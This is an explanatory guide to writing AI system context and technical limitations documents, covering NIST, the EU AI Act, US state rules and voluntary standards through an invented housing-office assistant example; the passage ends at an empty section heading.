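# Documenting what an AI system is for, where it runs, what it can do and where it fails

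## What the two documents are and how a document can reduce risk

AI documentation is the written record of what an AI system is for, how people built and tested it, and where nobody should rely on it. Developers have used recognised formats for these records since about 2018, at first for training data and later for models and whole products. Two documents matter most to an organisation deciding whether and how to use a particular system. The system context document states the system's intended purpose and the uses its maker excludes. It describes the deployment context, which is the users, affected people, languages, inputs, connected systems and human roles around the system. It also lists the system's capability classes, which are categories for what it can take in, produce or do. The technical limitations document covers the system's knowledge limits, which are the dates, subjects or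 places beyond which it lacks the information to answer correctly. It also covers unreliable-output conditions, which are recognisable circumstances in which people know or expect the system to make more errors. It gives the evidence for each limit and condition. Some organisations use other names for these documents, and some keep both in one file.

In an invented example, a city housing office runs an assistant that answers tenants by text chat and telephone, reads photographs of letters, and can book or move repair appointments. It handles 10,000 conversations a month.

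### Model and system, provider and deployer

The language model is only one part of the assistant. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the AI model as only its architecture and its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The AI system is the whole working product. In the housing office, it includes the model, its standing instructions, the store of housing rules it searches, the software that turns speech into text, the booking tool, the chat window and a filter that checks answers before a tenant sees them.

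The distinction matters because a model and a system built on it can fail in different ways. Suppose the city changed its repair deadlines after the model's training ended. The model alone would give the old deadlines, but the assistant may give the new ones because it looks them up. The model may also handle a written repair request correctly, while a caller on a bad line gets an appointment for flat 50 instead of flat 15 because the speech software misheard. A housing office that copied its limitations document from the model's developer would list outdated deadlines, which are not a limit of the assistant, and omit the speech errors. Components may behave differently once someone joins them into a system, as Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit.

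There is less agreed practice for documenting a whole AI system than for documenting a model. Amironesei and Dunietz leave systems out of their draft because NIST judges system-level documentation less mature and found too little literature to standardise. When the draft was still an outline, CDT urged NIST to add clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July 2026 draft does not include it. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and has said the next version may be final.

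Responsibility is divided between the assistant's provider and its deployer. Suppose a software company built the assistant around a language model licensed from an AI laboratory, and sells it under the company's own name. The company is the provider, and the housing office, which uses the assistant under its own authority, is the deployer. An office that commissioned the assistant and supplied it under its own name would hold both roles, which can affect its legal duties. The provider knows how the assistant did in testing, but the office knows which languages its tenants speak and what its clerks have time to check, so neither can write both documents well alone. They may also find it hard to supply the information the other lacks. Winecoff and Bogen note that a team using another organisation's model often cannot talk to the people who made it, and that those people may not have foreseen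 the use. The provider informs the deployer mainly through the instructions for use, which cover the assistant's purpose, proper use and limits.

### Who reads them

The readers want different things from the same record. In the housing office they might be these:

| Reader | What they look for | Decision that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approver (head of the housing service) | Purpose, excluded uses, the worst known failures | Whether to launch, and for which tasks |
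| Operator (staff who run the assistant) | Connected systems, permitted actions, signs of trouble | When to suspend bookings or close the telephone line |
| Reviewer (clerk who checks answers) | Conditions in which answers often go wrong | Which conversations to check, and how closely |
| Auditor | Evidence and dates behind each stated limit | Whether to accept the record or require a correction |
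| Affected person (tenant) | What the assistant cannot do, in plain words | Whether to rely on an answer or ask for a person |

One text will not serve all five. Winecoff and Bogen point to technical reports on large models that run past 50 pages, which suit researchers but few other readers. Separate versions serve readers better but take more work to maintain, and a fact corrected in one version can stay wrong in another. A sensible compromise is for the housing office to keep one full record and regenerate short extracts for clerks and tenants whenever the record changes.

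### From datasheets to system cards

The formats now in use took shape within about four years. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. It gave developers a common set of questions to answer about why people assembled a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses they recommend. Later that year Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for a product's testing and safety. A FactSheet covers the AI service that a customer buys, which may contain several models, and makes the supplier answerable for the statement.

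Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists what a model card covers, including intended uses, "off-label" uses (unintended but predictable), descriptions of the training and evaluation data, ethical considerations and measured performance. The lasting addition was to break performance down by affected group, instrument and deployment environment. A speech recogniser can have acceptable overall accuracy but fail most callers with one accent, and only the breakdown reveals this.

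Meta introduced system cards in February 2022. Nekesha Green and colleagues there argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture because the same image classifier may help flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. Their card showed step by step how a system processes an actual input. OpenAI made a related argument in its comments to NTIA, saying that a system's effects depend on its use, its setting and safeguards such as access controls and monitoring, which a document about the model alone leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic have since used the name "system card" for the long safety reports they publish with new models. Such a report can be useful to the company that builds the housing assistant, but it cannot cover the office's booking tool or its tenants, so the office still has to document those.

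### When a document is a control

In risk management, a control is a measure that lowers a risk and leaves evidence that someone carried it out, such as a locked door with an entry log. Whether a document is a control depends on what people do with it.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose testers find that the assistant misreads one handwritten letter in ten, and tenants send photographs of 400 such letters a month, so it misreads 40. If the provider records the limit and nobody acts on it, there are still 40 misreadings. If the office reads the entry and sends every handwritten letter to a clerk, who catches 36 of the errors, four remain, but the clerk has to check 400 letters. The entry lowers the risk only by changing what the office does. If clerks had already been reading every handwritten letter, the same accurate, well-evidenced entry would not have lowered the risk.

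A line in either document is useful if it could change someone's decision. The head of the housing service might approve the assistant for repairs but refuse it for eviction notices. The office might restrict access, for instance by letting the assistant move appointments only for tenants who have confirmed their identity. A clerk's reading list might change, as it did with the handwritten letters. Or the document might specify when an operator switches bookings off, say after a certain number of wrong appointments in a week. The dated approval, the access rule, the log of checks and the record of the shutdown are the evidence that a control requires.

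Banking offers a current example of a stated purpose used in this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States, and its framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, OCC (2026), has sixteen components. The first is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", and documentation is listed separately as the fourteenth. This suggests that the regulator sees a system's purpose as a limit on what a bank may do with it, in addition to any duty to keep records.

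Writing a document can also change decisions before anyone reads it. To fill in a limitations document, someone has to ask the speech team about bad telephone lines and the booking team about double bookings, and may find that nobody tested either. Amironesei and Dunietz call this a process-driven effect of documentation, meaning it would occur even if the organisation threw the finished document away. They expect internal decisions to improve because the work gathers information otherwise scattered across teams. The benefit depends on writing the document during development. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners who put it off forget details, leave questions blank or paste in text about a different system. These shortcuts are understandable, since the people who write the record are often not the ones who benefit from it.

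Little is known about how much risk documentation removes in practice. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 papers with empirical findings, and found little evidence tying documentation directly to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with any empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. In one study they describe, a researcher gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them documentation for the dataset as well. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, but both groups had trouble working out what to do about the problems. The study is small and concerns datasets, so it should not carry much weight, but the difficulty it found would stop a document from working as a control.

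### Documentation as publicity

A company may also publish a document to reassure customers or to look open. For this reason, Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency. A company can keep complete records and release none of them, or release documents that may omit the most important details.

NTIA gives examples of gaps in what large developers disclose. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a single web collection. For Llama 2, the company said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. Google published a card for PaLM 2 with intended uses and known limitations, but at the time it had published nothing for Bard, the chat service people were using. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer doesn't have the missing information or prefers not to disclose it.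 NTIA also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who called the periodic reports of social media platforms "transparency theater". Researchers who have checked published model cards find many incomplete.

Publishing documentation also helps people outside the organisation make decisions. A buyer can compare two housing assistants, and a tenant who learns that the assistant misreads handwriting can telephone instead. But Amironesei and Dunietz warn that evaluation results that help a customer judge whether a product suits them can also help an attacker. If testers found wording that makes the assistant move another tenant's appointment, the operator would need that wording in full, but it should not appear on the office's website. An organisation that writes only the public version will therefore leave out some of what its own staff need.

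### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, is the best-known request for the content of both documents. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Map is about establishing context, and three of its items bear directly on the two documents. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains their wording, and *Map*, a chapter of the companion Playbook, suggests ways to carry them out.

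Under MAP 1.1, NIST wants an organisation to understand and document the system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the laws, norms and expectations that apply, and the settings where it will be deployed. This includes considering the types of users and their expectations, possible good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind all of these. The Playbook's suggestions include asking whether something other than AI would do the job more reliably, which for the housing office might be a better telephone menu. The material under MAP 1.1 forms the core of the system context document, though the advice on reviewing "off-label" uses comes under MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance.

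Under MAP 2.1, an organisation defines the specific tasks the system will support and the methods that carry them out. NIST reasons that a clearer and narrower task makes benefits and risks easier to map. For example, "answer questions about repairs from the office's own rules" is specific enough for a tester to check, unlike "help tenants". The methods MAP 2.1 gives as examples are classifiers, generative models and recommenders. None of these describes software that books appointments, so the housing office has to add that description itself.

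The technical limitations document comes from MAP 2.2, which covers the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. MAP 2.2 also sets a standard for adequacy. The documentation should give "sufficient information to assist relevant AI actors when making decisions" and acting on them, which comes close to treating the document as a control. In the Playbook, designers first define the knowledge limits, then confirm and refine them through testing. NIST also suggests recording the conditions outside intended use and any dependence on other data or systems, and testing the arrangement of people and software under nearly real conditions.

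According to NIST, an organisation that has completed the map function should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The Playbook also allows a no-go decision when the risk is prohibitively difficult to map. On that view, a housing office that cannot find out how its assistant handles telephone calls has a reason to keep it off the telephone rather than launch it there and leave the field blank.

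The three items are due for revision, but it is unclear how much of their text will change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress and that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had published no draft by early December 2026, and it will update the Playbook only after the revision is finished. The substance of the three items looks likely to survive because none of them names the listed subjects, although MAP 1.1 mentions effects on "the planet".

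On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. The framework keeps its old name on NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last changed the day after the order. A housing office that cites MAP 2.2 in its own documents would do well to name version 1.0 of the framework and copy out the wording, in case the numbering changes.

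## Finding out which laws and standards require the documents

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a housing office that skips MAP 1.1 breaks no law. Other rules do bind, and some of them oblige a supplier to write much of what belongs in the two documents. Which rules apply depends on the organisation's role, the decisions the system affects and the places where people use it. A provider or deployer can find out in four steps:

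1. Establish the organisation's role for each part of the system. Write down who supplies the model, the finished product and any bought-in component, and under whose name.
2. Establish the risk category. List every decision about a person that the output can influence, such as who gets a flat, a loan or a job.
3. Establish the jurisdiction, meaning where the provider sells the system, where the deployer is, and where people use the output.
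4. For each rule that applies, look up the required contents, the reader and the start date.

In the housing example, the first step identifies the AI laboratory, the software company and the office, but their roles can change. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An office that started using its repairs assistant to rank applicants for flats would take on the provider's documentation duties.

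### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act places its fullest documentation duties on providers of high-risk systems. Most of these systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Others are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, or help keep those products safe. An assistant that answers questions about repairs and books appointments probably falls outside both groups, but one that assessed applications for social housing would come under Annex III.

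A provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the duty to document but shortened the registration entry for such systems.

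The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which had faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said this was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities, such as a city's eligibility tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

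Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that check certain products before sale. The European Commission's *Article 11* has the current wording, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* lists the nine items the documentation must contain at minimum.

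Item 1 of that list resembles a system context document. It covers the system's intended purpose, version, user interface and instructions for use, and the hardware and software it interacts with. Item 3 is close to a technical limitations document, since it includes the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight measures and specifications for input data. A provider that already keeps these two documents still has most of the file to write. It must describe how it built the system, including any pre-trained parts from other companies, and supply test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and describe its risk management, later changes to the system and its plan for monitoring after release.

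Regulation 2026/1744 removed nothing from Annex IV, but it lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps" supply the information in a simplified manner. Firms that choose this route have to use a form that the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. SMEs already had this option, so the change mainly helps the mid-caps. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are firms too big to be SMEs, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The amended article sets no deadline for the form, so a small company would do better to start collecting the Annex IV information now than to wait.

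The deployer receives a different document. Nothing in Article 11 entitles a housing office to see the Annex IV file, but under Article 13 the provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain:

- who the provider is and how to reach it
- the intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
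- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups and specifications for input data
- help with interpreting the output, and the oversight measures that Article 14 requires
- changes the provider has already planned, maintenance needs, expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

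The Act describes the conditions that make outputs unreliable as circumstances that affect accuracy. For a tool that reads photographed payslips to assess housing applications, these might include handwriting and poor light. The Act doesn't list knowledge limits separately, but they fit under "limitations of performance". It calls for results by group only "when appropriate", so the provider judges whether to report them. An office whose applicants speak several languages should ask for those results in the contract, because a provider could otherwise leave them out and still argue that its instructions were complete.

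Article 27 also requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who it may affect, and how people will oversee it, which covers a good part of a system context document. Since July, a deployer has been able to refer to its data protection assessment for anything that assessment already covers, and the EU's AI Office is due to supply a questionnaire template.

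### When a supplier excludes a use

Companies must also share information about limitations with each other. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. For the housing company, these suppliers would include its speech software vendor. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

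The July regulation specifies that when someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with the new provider and, where relevant, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". Authorities can now fine a company that fails to do so. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

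This gives a supplier a reason to exclude more uses than it needs to. Suppose the housing company writes that the assistant must not assess eligibility. That is useful information if it reflects the assistant's design and the company's tests. But the company may add the sentence only to protect itself. An office that uses the assistant to assess eligibility anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has no right to the company's list of failures. An approver who sees a long list of excluded uses should therefore ask which of them the provider has tested.

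### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the laboratory behind the housing assistant, have separate duties that began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and the July regulation did not change what they require.

Annex XI of the Act lists the contents of a technical file that the AI Office and national authorities can request. The file covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can include it and its acceptable use policy. It also covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output types, licence, training process and data, computing power and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, also include their evaluation results and adversarial testing.

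Annex XII is a shorter list for companies that build systems on the model. It repeats the intended tasks, acceptable use policy and types of input and output, and adds practical details such as the maximum input size and the tools needed for integration. It has no item for limitations, but Article 53 requires the documentation to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A laboratory that only fills in the Annex XII items has arguably not done enough, and the housing company can cite Article 53 when it asks for more. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both lists unless the model carries systemic risk.

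The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two lists. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, so a laboratory can fill in one form and release different parts to each. Signing the Code is voluntary. In summer 2025 Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to show in some other way that their documentation meets the Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union notes in the July regulation that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find a completed form inadequate.

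### State and federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general law equivalent to Articles 11 and 13. California regulates the largest models, Colorado regulates tools that influence important decisions, and the federal government sets terms for the AI its agencies buy.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. Frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the required contents: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use, and a way for users to contact the developer. Large developers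 must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. A developer can put all of this in a system card.

For the housing company, an SB 53 report is a place to start, because it will show whether the laboratory's terms rule out any of the company's plans. But the statute requires the report to list only the model's types of output, not its types of input, so a report could comply without mentioning whether the model accepts photographs, which the assistant depends on. The report also doesn't have to cover ordinary limitations such as misread handwriting, which fits the law's focus on catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose such a risk in future and that legislators may then need to act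 again.

Older summaries of Colorado's AI law are out of date. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that required documentation from developers, but it never took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the Act's replacement on 14 May 2026, and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

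The duty on developers therefore still stands, in a narrower form. It covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, lending, insurance, residential leases and essential government services. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses
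- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the technology
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and meaningful human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

The developer must also notify deployers of material updates and of changes to the intended use or limitations within a reasonable time, and must keep its records for at least three years. The statute requires disclosure of known limitations more directly than the EU's Annex XII does. But it covers only known limitations, so a developer that never tested its product on bad telephone lines has no limitation of that kind to report.

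The act probably does not cover the housing assistant. It excludes routine scheduling and customer service triage that do not materially influence access to a service. It also excludes tools that give consumers information through conversation, provided that nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. As in the EU, a written exclusion can release a supplier from the duty to document. If the assistant began refusing repairs to tenants in arrears, the exclusion would be hard to defend. A Colorado city should also ask its lawyers whether it counts as a "person doing business in Colorado", which is how the act defines a deployer.

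The state's detailed rules were still unfinished in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the start date, and asked for at least twelve months after publication. The draft of 6 October kept 1 January as the start date. In a covering letter, the attorney general's department offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint about timing is fair, but a developer can start on its documentation before the rules are final, because the statute already lists the contents. California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds and, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them, centre on notices and rights for consumers.

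Federal purchasing rules apply to vendors through contracts. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on the large language models that federal agencies buy. It carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so it deals mainly with whether models are truthful and neutral. Under the memorandum, agencies should obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a channel for feedback. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum doesn't bind cities, but a company that sells to federal agencies will have these documents, and a city buyer can ask for copies.

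### Voluntary standards

An organisation may also choose to follow a standard, or a customer may require one. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. Its controls call for technical documentation suited to each group of readers, information for users, and checks that people use a system as its documentation describes. The organisation decides what the documents contain, and it can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. A certificate therefore shows that the housing company has a process for documentation, but not that the company found the assistant's trouble with handwriting.

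ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, is more useful to someone starting a document from scratch. It gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people, and organisations cannot be certified against it. Its headings include the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, models, location, languages, affected people, and likely benefits and harms. The housing office could use most of these as headings in its system context document.

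AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, so it is relevant to the assistant's ability to book and move appointments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines an audit with repeated technical tests of the agent. Documentation is a small part of the standard, and the 2025 text included a transparency policy and a store of model cards and datasheets. The test results are probably more useful to a buyer than those documents, because the tests are run on the working agent. The start-up revises the standard often, so a contract should name the version.

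The template that Amironesei and Dunietz drafted for NIST, numbered AI 300-1, has the most detailed set of fields of these voluntary texts, although it covers only datasets and models. The basic model template has eight fields:

| Field | Status in the basic template |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required |
| Intended use | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional |
| Design | Optional |
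| Training | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended |

A document that only identified the model would conform. NIST wants one template to work for every kind of organisation and model, so it leaves stricter demands to "profiles", which adapt the template to a particular setting. The draft's default profile raises intended use to a recommended entry. It also adds an entry for limitations, which is recommended if the provider knows that people are likely to try the model on something it is technically unsuited to. The entry for out-of-scope uses stays optional. Even under this profile, a provider can leave every recommended field blank and still claim conformity.

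That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, where NIST notes that stating an out-of-scope use can reduce the risk of someone accidentally using a model that way. Buyers can make up for this weakness by writing a profile, which anyone may do. A profile can make optional fields compulsory but cannot loosen the basic template's requirements. A group of housing offices, for example, could write one that requires intended use, limitations and out-of-scope uses, then include it in their tenders.

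NIST leaves out whole systems partly because practice is immature and partly because it has found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. Developers often ship a model with a filter that checks its output, and documenting the two together would seem natural. But if the documentation covers the housing assistant's filter, it is unclear why it shouldn't also cover the rule store, the speech software and the booking tool. NIST asked reviewers for suggestions, and it expects much of the guidance to work for a model with its surrounding components after some adaptation.

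NIST intends to pass the finished draft to the American committee that takes part in international AI standards work. If the international committee accepts it, experts from other countries will be able to change it, including which fields are required. A company can use the template now but shouldn't write a contract that depends on its current numbering.

### Reading off the required contents

With the role, risk category and jurisdiction settled, an organisation can find its obligations in the table.

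| Source | Who must write | For whom | Required fields | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities, notified bodies | Purpose, versions, connected systems, development, tests, capabilities and limitations, oversight, risk management, monitoring | Starts 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
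| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Purpose, expected accuracy and what affects it, foreseeable risks, oversight, maintenance; inputs and logs where relevant | Same dates as Article 11 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, inputs and outputs, training, computing power, energy | In force since 2 August 2025 |
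| EU AI Act, Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies building on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable use, inputs and outputs, integration, training data | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | The public | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions, contact channel | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer of technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Deployer | Intended and harmful uses, training data categories, known limitations, instructions for use and review | Starts 1 January 2027; xAI has challenged it |
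| Federal memorandum M-26-04 | Vendor of a large language model | Federal agency buying it | Acceptable use policy, model, system or data card, user guidance, feedback channel | Issued December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation seeking certification | Users, partners, regulators | The organisation decides for each group of readers | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisation assessing a system's impact | Its own managers and other interested parties | None; suggests purpose, uses, data, setting, affected people, impacts | Voluntary guidance |
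| AIUC-1 | Company seeking certification for an agent | Auditor, customers | Evidence for each control, including test results | Voluntary; often revised |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Organisation claiming conformity | The public | Enough to identify the model; the rest is optional or recommended | Draft; comments closed 16 September 2026 |

If the housing office were in the EU and used the assistant only for repairs, the company would probably owe it no instructions under Article 13. The laboratory would owe the company the Annex XII information, and the assistant would have to make clear to tenants that they are dealing with an AI, as the law has required since August 2026. In Colorado, the company would probably have no duty to document the assistant, because of the exclusions for scheduling and information tools. So the law in either place would probably not produce a complete version of either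 document.

The office can fill the gap through its contract, and it should ask for the terms before signing, while the company still wants the sale. The Article 13 list is the best starting point because it is meant for deployers and covers both purpose and limits. The office should add knowledge limits, results for each language its tenants speak and every action the assistant can take in the booking system. It should also require notice of material changes, as Colorado does, because a limitations document that was accurate at signing can become wrong when the laboratory replaces the model.

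## Writing the system context document: purpose, excluded uses and setting

A contract can give the housing office a right to information, but someone still has to turn that information into a document that staff can use. The system context document opens with the purpose. Suppose the software company's sales page describes the assistant like this:

> Our intelligent assistant helps residents with all their housing needs, day or night, in the language they prefer.

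Nobody could test this. "Residents" may or may not include private renters and people on the waiting list. "Helps" could mean reading out a telephone number or cancelling an appointment. "All their housing needs" takes in evictions and applications for flats, which the company never designed the assistant to handle, and "the language they prefer" promises languages it never tried. The page also omits what an operator most needs to know, which is that the assistant can change bookings. A corrected version might be:

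> The assistant answers tenants' questions about repairs to city-owned flats, using the office's published repair rules. It explains repair letters that tenants photograph. It books and moves repair appointments for tenants who have confirmed their identity. It does not assess housing applications or advise on rent arrears or eviction, and it passes those questions to a clerk.

This wording is duller, but a clerk can compare a conversation with it and decide whether the assistant kept to its purpose. The office can test the wording before launch by having two clerks separately mark which of the same 100 past enquiries fall within the purpose. If they disagree about 20 of them, the wording needs work. The sample has to include enquiries that the writer meant to exclude, because two clerks working from the sales page would mark even those as within the purpose and agree perfectly.

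### Filling in the fields

The purpose statement describes the task, and NIST suggests also recording the system's minimum functionality, the least it must do to be worth having. For the assistant, the minimum might be that nine in ten tenants who ask for an appointment get one without speaking to a clerk. If only six in ten do, the office has a reason to ask whether an online form would work just as well.

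Users and affected people need separate entries. When a woman calls about her father's broken heating, she is the user and he is the person affected. If the assistant books a plumber for the wrong week, the plumber and the neighbour below the leaking bathroom are also affected. An entry is testable if someone could count the people in it, so "tenants who have asked the office for an interpreter" is a better entry than "vulnerable tenants". NIST recommends working with community groups on the limits of acceptable deployment, and a tenants' association may well know about users the office has missed, such as people who call on behalf of several neighbours.

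To identify the decision influenced, the writer asks what would have happened if the output had been different. One of NIST's examples is a hiring system, where a change in performance alters how many candidates get an interview. The assistant influences the date of a repair visit and also decisions that tenants make themselves. If it wrongly tells a tenant that she must pay for a new boiler part, she may never report the fault. The office will have made no decision, and its log will contain only a short, polite conversation. The entry should therefore list tenants' decisions as well as the office's own.

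Testers can check an excluded use once its entry includes what the assistant should do when someone tries it anyway. For example, if the assistant should pass eviction questions to a clerk, a tester can ask 50 differently worded eviction questions and count how many the assistant passes on.

Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that people are likely to attempt. NIST advises organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed AI tools. The best sources for this field are logs of what tenants already ask and frank conversations with staff. For example, tenants will photograph eviction notices because the assistant accepts letters. A former partner who knows a tenant's date of birth may move the tenant's appointment. A busy clerk may paste in an applicant's file and ask for a summary. Each entry should include who would do it and why it would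 tempt them, because a tester can't act on a general statement such as "The system may be misused".

The entry should list languages separately for each channel. The language model may handle typed Arabic well, but telephone calls in Arabic also depend on the speech software, so an entry that lists only "Arabic" is ambiguous. The entry should also specify places, because rules differ between buildings. If a housing association manages some of the city's blocks under its own repair rules, the entry should exclude those blocks by name. NIST's list for analysing context also includes the time frame and the physical environment. For example, a tenant might call this assistant at two in the morning and have to shout over running water.

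The inputs field records the form of each input, any limit on it, and what happens to any other input. The entry "Photographs of letters" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether the assistant accepts a ten-page tenancy agreement. A better entry is "Photographs of single-page letters; the assistant asks the tenant to call about anything longer", which a reader can test in a minute. Capability classes go in a separate field.

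For each connected system, the entry should state whether the housing assistant can only read it or also change it, and the assumptions about it that the assistant depends on. These assumptions matter because an AI system can get worse when a system it relies on changes, even if nobody has touched the AI system itself. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them on the ward afterwards and sets looser alarm thresholds for patients with low scores. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now have a different meaning from those the ward system's vendor tested it on, so the ward system may miss patients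 it used to catch. Similarly, if the repair contractor changed its calendar from one-hour to two-hour visits, the housing assistant could start giving tenants the wrong finishing times.

The human role in a system is easy to overstate. NIST asks organisations to identify whether a system will support or replace human decisions, and simple arithmetic will often show whether the answer is credible. For example, the office might write that a clerk checks every handwritten letter. At 400 letters a month and three minutes each, the checks would take 20 hours a month, so the entry is false if nobody's rota includes that time.

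The last field gives the version and owner. A system with several components needs a version number for each, because a vendor can replace the underlying model and significantly change a product's accuracy without the customer doing anything, as in one of CERRE's cases. The entry should give the versions of the model, the standing instructions, the rule store and the speech software. The owner should be a person with the authority to correct the document. A reviewer can test both parts by comparing the listed versions with the running system and asking the owner a question.

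### Borrowing the operational design domain

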